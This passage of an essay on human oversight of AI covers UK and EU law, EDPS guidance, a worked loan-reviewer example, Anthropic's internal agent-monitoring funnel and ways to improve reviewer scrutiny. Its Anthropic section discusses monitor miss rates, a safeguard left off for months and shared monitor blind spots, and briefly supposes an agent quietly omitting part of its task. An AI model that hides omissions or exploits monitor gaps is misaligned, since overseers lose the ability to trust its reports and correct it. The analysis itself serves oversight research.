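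The bigger change concerns when organisations can make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The EU prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. The UK generally allows them as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and provides human intervention. The UK keeps the stricter approach mainly for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

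This weakens an employer's motive for keeping a reviewer who only signs off on decisions, because the employer can automate them openly. But if most decisions have no reviewer, a human checks them only when someone complains, and the employer can overload the person who handles complaints too.

The ICO, the UK regulator, wrote its guidance on AI and data protection under the old law and put it under review when the Act passed. The guidance is more specific than the statute. Under it, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO thus treats a high rate of agreement as a reason to ask for more evidence, which is better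 than treating it as proof that reviewers didn't genuinely assess the outputs.

### What the EDPS recommends

The EDPS's September 2025 paper is guidance and expressly offers no legal interpretation. An employer would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

The paper rejects a dozen assumptions about human oversight. Some concern the technology, for instance that a system will stay within the conditions its designers expected, or will hand over to a person when a case is unusual. Others concern the reviewers, whom organisations assume to know what to do, to be able to do it and to want to. Three more affect how anyone should read the legislation:

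- *A decision isn't automated if a human supervises it.* Durham police used a tool called HART to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed its recommendation. Where people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants deployers to treat it as if it were deciding alone.
- *Explanations improve oversight.* In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations that came with simple, limited explanations made their choices less accurate. A provider could therefore add an explanation to help reviewers interpret the output, as Article 14 envisages, and make their decisions worse.
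- *Oversight can make up for a poor system.* IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge it.

The EDPS makes recommendations on working conditions, which the AI Act does not address. It recommends stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours, and gives the example of content moderators at subcontractors, who often have seconds to judge a violent image and receive no counselling afterwards. It also says reviewers should be able to override a system without fearing consequences from their employer. If a reviewer misses an alert because there were too many to manage, the organisation should examine why it assigned so many rather than focus on the reviewer's mistake.

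The EDPS also wants organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review", but it doesn't suggest a figure, because the time needed depends on the task. In its example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes a moment, while deciding whether it shows a traffic offence takes judgement.

Giving supervisors more time would not solve everything, because a loan officer with ten minutes per file might use them to protect the bank. The paper cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Those who saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias were no more inclined to follow them than those who saw recommendations from a system that was not. Participants also tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

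### One desk, 200 loan applications

Suppose a bank in the EU uses AI to recommend whether to grant personal loans, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk. It is 2028, so the postponed duties apply. One reviewer handles 200 applications in a seven-hour day, at two minutes each. She can override any recommendation but must give written reasons each time.

| Duty | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to override (AI Act, Article 14) | Met | She can reject any recommendation |
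| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | Probably met | A warning and some training may be enough |
| Competence and training (Article 26) | Unknown | Depends on her background and on what the bank taught her |
| Authority (Article 26) | Met on paper | Managers or the extra writing may discourage her from using it |
| Necessary support (Article 26) | Doubtful | Two minutes may be too short, and "support" may not include time |
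| Meaningful involvement (GDPR, Article 22) | Doubtful | Depends on whether she considers the relevant data and ever changes the result |

Two hundred reviews at two minutes each take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves her 20 minutes a day for writing up overrides. If written reasons take three minutes, she has time for six overrides, or 3% of applications. Any more would cut into her breaks or the time for reviewing other applications. If the AI were wrong on 5% of applications, she would need to override ten decisions a day, four more than she has time to write up.

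The written reasons would help the bank in court, since they are the sort of evidence Uber lacked. But they exist only for cases where she disagreed with the AI. An applicant who sues will usually be someone she refused in agreement with the AI, and that file will contain only a name and a timestamp. The bank would be in a stronger position if she wrote a line explaining every refusal, whatever the AI had recommended.

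Two minutes might still be enough for her to catch most of the likely mistakes if an application fits on one page and the mistakes are easy to see. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways inspectors might check, from simple checklists to expensive empirical tests. This desk would do well on a checklist, but only an empirical test, such as adding known errors to her queue, could resolve the doubtful rows.

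If a court found her involvement meaningless, the bank could still argue that automated decisions were necessary for the loan contract or that applicants had explicitly consented. It would then have to offer applicants human intervention and a chance to contest the result, so it would need a second reviewer with more time than the first. In the UK, it could generally rely on the same safeguards without proving an exception.

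The bank would bear most of the liability. As the deployer, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act. The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR is €20 million or 4%. An applicant who suffered damage could also claim compensation under the GDPR, but not under the AI Act. If an outside agency supplied a score that largely determined the result, the agency would also be answerable under the GDPR, following the SCHUFA judgment. The provider would be liable under the AI Act if its design had made effective oversight impossible, for example by hiding information the supervisor needed.

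The reviewer is neither the deployer nor the body that controls the data, so these fines would not normally fall on her. That is an improvement on Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the driver. But the bank could still discipline her for a bad decision, and neither law stops the bank from telling a journalist that a human approved the refusal.

### Should the law set a number?

A legal limit on cases per day, or a minimum time per case, would replace "necessary support" with a standard that reviewers can cite and inspectors can check quickly. Legislators already set staffing limits in some other occupations. Setting the same limit for every employer would also protect the careful ones. A bank that gives its reviewers six minutes per case has higher costs than a competitor that gives them two, and it gains little from the extra care if customers can't see the difference. A limit would also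 make the person who sets the quota accountable for it before anyone is harmed.

A minimum review time would be hard to set. The EDPS's photographs need different amounts of time even though they look identical, and a proper check of a mortgage takes longer than one of a small overdraft. Lawmakers would have to set a separate minimum for each kind of decision and revise it whenever the software improved. The bank's desk would already meet a two-minute minimum, whether or not the reviewer caught anything. A six-minute minimum would limit her to 70 cases a day, so the bank would need two more reviewers or have a longer queue. A minimum would also make selective review harder, since a reviewer who sensibly spends ten minutes on a risky application and 20 seconds on a routine one would break the rule most of the time. Some employers might avoid the cost by dropping the reviewer and looking for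 an exception to Article 22.

Both sides have reasonable arguments, but the objections are strongest against a single fixed limit for everybody. Regulators could instead require each employer to set its own limit and prove that reviewers catch serious errors at that workload, much as Green would require agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Employers without such evidence could be given a default limit. This would give employers a reason to run tests that many now prefer to avoid, and an employer with a good system and a fast, accurate reviewer could exceed the default. Such a rule would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to judge the quality of a test instead of checking a number on a timesheet. For decisions that are both serious and fairly uniform, a fixed minimum may be justified even though it is crude.

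## Supervising AI agents inside Anthropic

An employer could comply with these laws without telling the public how closely its staff check AI. Anthropic has published more about this than most employers. Since late 2025 it has released two studies of its workforce, figures on how it monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and a report disclosing a long-running failure in one of its safeguards. With these publications, the four premises about thinning oversight can be tested on a single employer.

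Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the agents and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic is also an atypical employer because it builds AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) suggest that the company could be an early indicator of changes elsewhere, but acknowledge that it doesn't represent most firms.

### More agents than anyone can watch

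Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, AI usage data, calendars, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. They found that by August 2026, the agents that employees personally directed were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

The ratio of six to one compares agents' running time with employees' working hours, so it doesn't mean that everyone has six agents to check. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person. For agents, they added up the running time of every agent and subagent (a helper that an agent starts), leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. Six to one is therefore 240 agent hours a week per employee. This could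 be six agents running side by side through the working day, fewer than two running around the clock, or one agent that shares its task among five subagents and delivers a single result.

The agents in these sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. An agent also waits while its user is at lunch, in a meeting or asleep, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the time users were overloaded. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the waiting is harmless and even useful, since an agent that waits for instructions isn't acting without them. But a manager who sees idle agents as waste has a reason to want quicker answers, and the easiest way for users to answer faster is to check the agents' work less.

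Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. For non-technical staff as a whole, it would take about half the working week. Hochstein gives the figures for individual departments:

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
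| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read would get through less than a tenth of it. Reading everything would be a strange goal, though, since automated tests can check part of the code and few managers read every draft their staff produce. But at this volume supervisors have to choose what to look at, and their oversight is only as good as that choice.

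Anthropic's engineers get plenty of requests from their agents but can't tell which ones matter. One engineer compared the agents to children who treat an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger as equally urgent. The problem was different in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, where the longest delays came from operators who hadn't noticed that a drone needed them.

Employees have responded with meta-work, the study's term for tasks such as writing instructions for agents, building tools to track them, coordinating them and reviewing their results. It rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and to 29% in the infrastructure group. Some employees have also delegated part of the supervision. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests and an agent that reviews another's output. This is the extra layer of management we would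 expect from Simon's argument. The rise in meta-work doesn't show that people check agents' work more, since building a dashboard also counts.

People outside Anthropic do similar work. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. On average, they spent more than six hours a week checking AI output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, and 41% said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain. Glean, an AI company, sponsors the institute that ran the survey. Still, the 41% figure is more direct evidence of weak checking than anything in Anthropic's workforce study, and it comes from more ordinary workplaces.

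### Pressure to move fast

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, quotes an Anthropic employee who described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Employees also start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. One remark isn't enough to establish how common the feeling is, and it describes a company culture rather than a throughput target like naviHealth's. The pressure is closer to what Ranganathan and Ye found at the technology company they studied, where people filled the time AI saved with more AI output.

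The growth in output is better documented. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of commits (recorded changes to code) per engineer rose 5.1 times. Suppose an engineer used to make 20 commits a week and a colleague spent five minutes reviewing each, or 100 minutes in total. The engineer now makes 102, which would take eight and a half hours to review at the same pace. To finish in 100 minutes, the colleague would have just under a minute for each.

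Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is mildly reassuring, because reviews wouldn't delay work if people approved code without checking it. The bottleneck also gives the company a reason to shorten or automate reviews.

To check whether quality had suffered, Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by people with code written by agents on several measures, such as how often somebody later corrected or deleted it, and found no difference. This supports the view that people can safely spend less time on each change. But people can correct only the errors they find, so a low correction rate could mean either that the code is good or that few people are checking it. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't capture every aspect of quality.

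More commits don't necessarily mean more finished software either. Diario TI cites *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 500,000 developers. The paper associates successive generations of AI coding tools with a 240% rise in commits but only a 30% rise in published releases. Testing and review may account for some of the difference, which would mean they still filter out a good deal of code.

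### Supervising with skills that fall out of use

Reviewing code takes skill as well as time. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions. Some employees worried that if Claude writes most of the code, they may lose the coding skills they need to supervise it. The company calls this the "paradox of supervision". One employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it.

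This resembles Bainbridge's argument about plant operators, and the interviews suggest how it might happen. An engineer who tracks down a fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns how the system works by doing so. When Claude goes straight to the fault, the engineer doesn't learn this. A security engineer described a clever solution from Claude that was dangerous in a way only someone with experience would recognise.

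Other employees disagreed. One said the skills could come back if needed, and another had lost practice only in minor tasks such as making charts. A third thought the worry made sense only if coding would return to how it used to be. That answer works for people who only want to produce code, but a supervisor may need to understand code for as long as the company relies on people to check it. Some engineers do certain tasks without Claude to keep their skills.

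Most respondents were still fairly cautious in 2025. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, and they preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check, which is a sensible way to save attention. But people were stepping in less, according to the session records. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21. The tasks had also become harder.

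The employees volunteered their answers, were not anonymous and worked for the company that makes the tool. They reported their worries, but nobody tested whether they had become worse at finding errors.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work after a general instruction, under a person's supervision.

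Anthropic is also hiring fewer of the people who might become its next experienced supervisors, as junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires. Hochstein warns that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. Bainbridge had the same concern about process plants. A single company can postpone the problem by hiring experienced people from other companies, but this doesn't increase the industry's supply of them.

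### From a billion decisions to 50 cases

Individual employees are only one part of Anthropic's oversight. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish how well they oversee their agents, and gave the company's own figures. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards, partly to find problems that develop gradually across several agents.

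| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agents at work at any one time on the main internal platform | about 30,000 |
| Decisions screened in August 2026 | more than 1 billion |
| Decisions blocked | about 1 in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards for further automated review | about 100,000 a week |
| Cases sent to people | about 50 a week |

People could not do this screening by hand. Approving a billion actions in August, at two seconds each, would have taken about 3,300 people working full time, and Anthropic has a little over 3,500 staff. Even if each person could supervise far more agents than operators supervised robots in the robot experiments, human approval of each action would have been a formality.

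Fifty cases a week, on the other hand, is manageable. If each took an hour, two people could examine them all with time to spare. They would work in far better conditions than the insurance reviewer with 200 cases a day, provided that the right 50 cases reached them.

People at Anthropic look at more than 50 pieces of agent work a week, because employees also read the results of agents they direct themselves, which the published funnel leaves out. An engineer judges whether the work is right, while the monitoring system looks mainly for dangerous or suspicious behaviour. An agent that quietly leaves out part of its task may take no action that a monitor would block. Somebody has to compare the result with the request to notice the omission, and an engineer who follows only a summary score might not do so.

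The main gap in the figures is the detection rate of Anthropic's internal monitor. Without it, the monitor's block rate of 1 in 47,000 decisions is ambiguous in the same way as an override rate. If every block was correct and the monitor missed 17% of dangerous actions, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode did in an early test, about 4,400 dangerous actions would have gone ahead in August. If it missed 1%, about 215 would have. The block rate is compatible with both, and the monitor's actual miss rate may be higher or lower than either figure.

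At the final step of the funnel, people see one flagged transcript in every 2,000, and automated review handles the rest. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000. If these figures cover the same transcripts, the system examines between 50 million and 100 million a week, and people see between one in a million and one in two million of those. This could be an excellent or very poor use of scarce attention, depending on what is in the transcripts they don't see.

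### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a safeguard that failed without anyone noticing. The company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on chats with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes this as an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

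These classifiers checked models' answers to people, so the failure doesn't show that the monitors on Anthropic's internal agents have similar gaps. The number of chats also doesn't indicate how many contractors, if any, asked for something dangerous.

The failure shows why this sort of gap can last. A filter that isn't running is harder to notice than reviewers who stop work, because no queue builds up for somebody to complain about. Conversations continue as normal and there are no alerts, which is also what a manager would hope to see from a working filter with nothing to catch. A working filter raises some false alarms, so zero alerts over millions of chats would have been suspicious. But somebody would have had to count the contractors' chats separately, because the missing alerts would be hard to spot in a company-wide total.

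The formal safeguard existed throughout but was absent from these chats, and no tired or hurried reviewer was responsible. Automation removes some causes of thinning, such as fatigue, but someone still has to confirm that it covers what it should. The same applies to the statement that a monitor screens 100% of agents' actions, whose value depends on whether the company's list of agents and actions is complete.

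### Who checks the monitors?

On the favourable reading, Anthropic has done what the defenders of reduced review recommend. Software does the high-volume review that people never could, and sends them a small number of serious cases that they have time to examine. Employees can then concentrate on whether the agents are doing the right work. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that a person who approved commands all day would probably catch less.

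The less favourable reading is that the company has shifted the problem from checking the agents to checking the monitors. This is an improvement, because a company can test one monitor far more thoroughly than it can test thousands of busy employees, but outsiders still need to know whether anybody checks the monitors properly.

A second monitor adds less protection the more its blind spots overlap with the first's. If two monitors each miss 17% of dangerous actions, about 3% get past both when their misses are independent, but 17% still get through when their blind spots are identical. Shared blind spots are a particular concern when similar models do the work and check it. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

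People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that automated review dismisses, but when serious problems are rare, a small sample that turns up nothing is weak evidence that the monitor works. Suppose they read 300 of 100,000 dismissed transcripts each week, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each, and find nothing serious. They could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the dismissed transcripts contain a serious problem, but 1% is still 1,000 a week. To rule out more than 50 a week, they would need to read about 6,000, which would take 500 hours, or more than 12 people working full time.

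In part of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to some unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and follow measurements like those in the funnel.

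In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, which makes good monitoring more important. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the document moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Outside evaluators with real access could test that assumption, but people who only read the company's own report can't.

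### What happens to responsibility

This case strongly supports the first premise, that human attention is limited, because nobody can read 424 hours of output in a week. It partly supports the second. The volume of output has clearly grown, but the only evidence that Anthropic rewards speed over care is a remark about pressure and a review process that has become a bottleneck. The missing filter illustrates the fourth premise well, because it left a safeguard weak for months without causing visible trouble.

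These premises could all be true at Anthropic even if its oversight hasn't weakened, because the automated monitors may have improved faster than individual attention declined. Showing that oversight has weakened would require evidence that employees and monitors together catch a smaller share of serious errors than they used to, and Anthropic's published figures don't include that share for any date.

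There is very little evidence on the third premise, that organisations assign responsibility without regard to whether people can check the work. One engineer in the 2025 interviews expected a future role to include "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Employees repeatedly said they needed to agree things face to face. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and the company connects this increase with people's need for trust and accountability. These details suggest that people still expect to answer for what their agents do, but they do not show what happens to people when an agent causes harm. An engineer with 100 agents and a 40-hour week would have 24 minutes a week for each, before any meetings. Whether it would be fair to hold that engineer responsible depends on how much of the checking the company has formally taken over, and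 on whether the engineer could find out that a monitor had stopped running.

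## Which changes to the job restore scrutiny

An engineer who directs 100 agents has 24 minutes a week for each. An employer can change how many agents each engineer directs, what it rewards, when reviewers see the AI's answer, and who is accountable for the workload. Researchers have tested few of these changes on people who review AI for a living, so much of the evidence comes from hospitals, airports and laboratories.

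### Limits on workload

The most direct remedy for overload is a cap on cases per person, and the best evidence for caps comes from nursing. In 2002, Linda Aiken and colleagues reported that, among surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals, each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days. The odds of "failure to rescue", meaning death after a complication, rose by the same amount. This second measure is closer to AI review, because preventing these deaths requires a nurse to notice that something is going wrong and act in time.

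Hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways. A stronger test came in 2016, when Queensland imposed minimum staffing ratios on some of its public hospitals. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared 27 of those hospitals with 28 others and found that deaths fell significantly only where the ratios applied. They estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

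These results support limiting caseloads, but extra nurses also give treatment, so only part of the benefit comes from noticing problems. A reviewer with more time might keep trusting the AI. Most employers also couldn't tell whether the limit had worked, because they don't count the errors their reviewers miss, whereas hospitals already count deaths.

When forecasts show more aircraft than an air traffic controller can handle, managers divide the airspace between more controllers or hold flights on the ground. This is a good model for supervising AI agents, which can wait more safely than aircraft can. British rules also give controllers at least 30 minutes of breaks for every two hours on duty. The comparison is weaker for supervisors watching for rare errors, since a controller is usually busy and sees a conflict develop within minutes.

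Flight-time rules limit pilots' hours. A 2003 analysis by Jeffrey Goode found that pilots who had been on duty for ten hours or more accounted for about 10% of duty hours but 20% of accidents involving human error. Similar limits would suit long monitoring shifts like that of Uber's safety driver, but they would not help a reviewer who has 200 cases in an ordinary seven-hour day.

### Breaks, rotation and fewer cases

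Short pauses take less working time than rotation. In experiments, pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes reduced the decline in vigilance. These pauses would take about 40 minutes of a seven-hour shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. They cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which a period of manual control made people better at monitoring the automation afterwards. Working without AI is slower, but it preserves the skills reviewers need.

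An employer that can't afford more reviewers can give its existing ones fewer cases, chosen by risk. The best test of this is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists advice. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. False positives did not rise significantly. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which help to show what screening missed, were 12% less common, though this difference could be due to chance.

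The MASAI trial is strong evidence that less human review can give better results. But a person still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show what happens when nobody looks at the low-risk cases.

Sorting scans by risk can also affect how people read them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German software that put scans the AI had classed as normal in a separate list so they could be read faster. Some radiologists read that list in the AI software and then switched to another program for the remaining scans, partly because the other program made discussion with colleagues easier. Such a list may be a sensible way to save time, but readers form an expectation before they look at the scans.

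Checking a random sample of the claims that a sorting tool doesn't select can reveal whether the tool is getting worse. Suppose 600 claims a day contain 30 errors, and the tool selects 60 claims that include 24 of them, leaving six errors in the other 540. If a reviewer also checks ten of those 540 at random each day, the sample should contain between five and six errors after 50 days. If the tool deteriorates and catches only 15 of the 30 errors, the sample should contain about 14 over the same period. At seven minutes per claim, these extra checks take 70 minutes a day, so the reviewer has to drop ten of the claims the tool selected or get help.

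### Rewards that don't favour one answer

If an employer frees up time but keeps a target for closed cases, reviewers will probably use the time to close more cases. The employer therefore also has to change reviewers' incentives, starting with who they work for.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers chose which auditor visited which factory, and independent teams repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. An insurer could copy much of it by having reviewers report to a department whose budget doesn't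 benefit from denials, though such a department may know less about the work and care less about delays.

Removing volume quotas takes away a reason to rush, though some people may then work too slowly. An employer can still count cases to plan staffing, as long as the count doesn't affect pay or discipline.

It is hard to make agreeing with the AI as much work as overriding it. At the bank with 200 loan applications a day, a written reason takes three minutes, so requiring one for every decision would take ten hours a day. If overrides needed no reasons, the bank would lose useful information about the AI's faults. It could instead ask reviewers to click one reason from a short list after every decision, whether they agree or disagree, and to write a full explanation for a random 5% of all decisions. The explanations would take half an hour a day, and the bank would also get evidence about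 cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI.

### Planted errors and airport screening

Employers can reward accuracy only if they can measure it. Airports measure it with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports, following EU rules, retrain screeners who miss too many of these threats. Those screeners must pass a test before they go back to work.

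At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the inserted images. That rate probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, because a screener who recognises the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 inserted images, 34% had a badly placed threat or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

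Planting can also improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners there also found the work more engaging. Performance data from these systems are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well they work.

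In their own experiments, students searched for rare letters on a screen while extra screens with known targets appeared among the others. In one, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were another. Students' detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the first letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the second, though the smaller rise could be chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the commonly planted target.

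An insurer that plants only wrong dates should therefore expect its reviewers to get better mainly at finding wrong dates. It needs to plant many kinds of error and add new kinds as appeals and audits reveal them. The students also saw one planted screen for every three real ones, which would take up a quarter of a reviewer's day. Planting a few errors to measure detection takes much less of reviewers' time than planting enough to improve it.

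Suppose an employer plants one error in every 100 cases. A reviewer with 200 cases a day will see 20 planted errors in ten days. If the reviewer catches 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors luck matters a lot. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, the Wilson method, uses the share caught, *p*, and the number planted, *n*:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

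With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%, so the reviewer may be missing most errors or catching more than three quarters of them. A colleague who catches 16 of 20 has an interval of about 58% to 92%, so the employer can't be confident that the colleague is better. If ten reviewers with the same workload together catch 120 of 200, the interval for the team narrows to about 53% to 67%. The results are therefore better for judging the workload than for ranking individuals. The calculation allows only for chance, so it can't correct for planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones.

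A planted refusal that a reviewer misses could also reach a patient, so the software must remove it before the insurer sends it out.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer whose review time is monitored can leave a file open while doing something else, and one who fears missing a planted error can reject anything doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, rotation or retraining. Employers could also report results only by team and agree with staff beforehand how they will use them. Reporting by team makes it harder to identify a careless individual, but 20 planted errors are weak evidence against an individual anyway.

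### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers usually see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. In the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists, detailed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

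Doctors have used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves think again, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately, with an explanation. Others either decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it.

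| | Advice shown immediately | Decide first, wait or click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist bad advice from the AI, though they still did worse on those questions than people without AI. It made no difference to overall accuracy. The three versions of cognitive forcing worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's advice is better than a short delay.

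Users found these designs more complex and mildly disliked them, but the average preference scores, 3.62 out of 5 with cognitive forcing and 3.78 without, were too close to show a clear difference. Higher ratings for liking and trusting a system went with worse performance when the AI was wrong, so an employer that chooses review software by user satisfaction may choose badly.

A newer experiment isolated the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. On those, trainees who judged first got 53.5% right, while those who saw the recommendation first got 37.3% right. With good advice, the results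 were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Most employers would not accept an AI that gave bad advice anywhere near half the time. If the one-point loss with good advice is real, judging first improves overall accuracy only when more than about 6% of recommendations are wrong. With an AI that is wrong less often than that, judging first would still make sense if accepting a bad recommendation did much more harm than rejecting a good one.

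Other tests have been less successful. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another about what would happen if a step changed, and a third about both. The first group accepted fewer faulty plans than the second, but no group clearly did better than people who answered no questions. Participants nevertheless rated the questions about changes as more helpful. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

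Another option is to have a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decide when they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure in *Beyond AI advice*. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, they calculated that it would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate. People who disagreed with bad advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

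This procedure therefore improves overall accuracy but is poor at catching the AI's mistakes. It also saves little labour. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, so every 100 cases would need about 133 human judgements. Judging first also gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the reviewer works out each answer unaided. Employers could reserve judging first for serious decisions, plus a few routine ones to keep reviewers in practice.

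### Power to stop, and responsibility for the caseload

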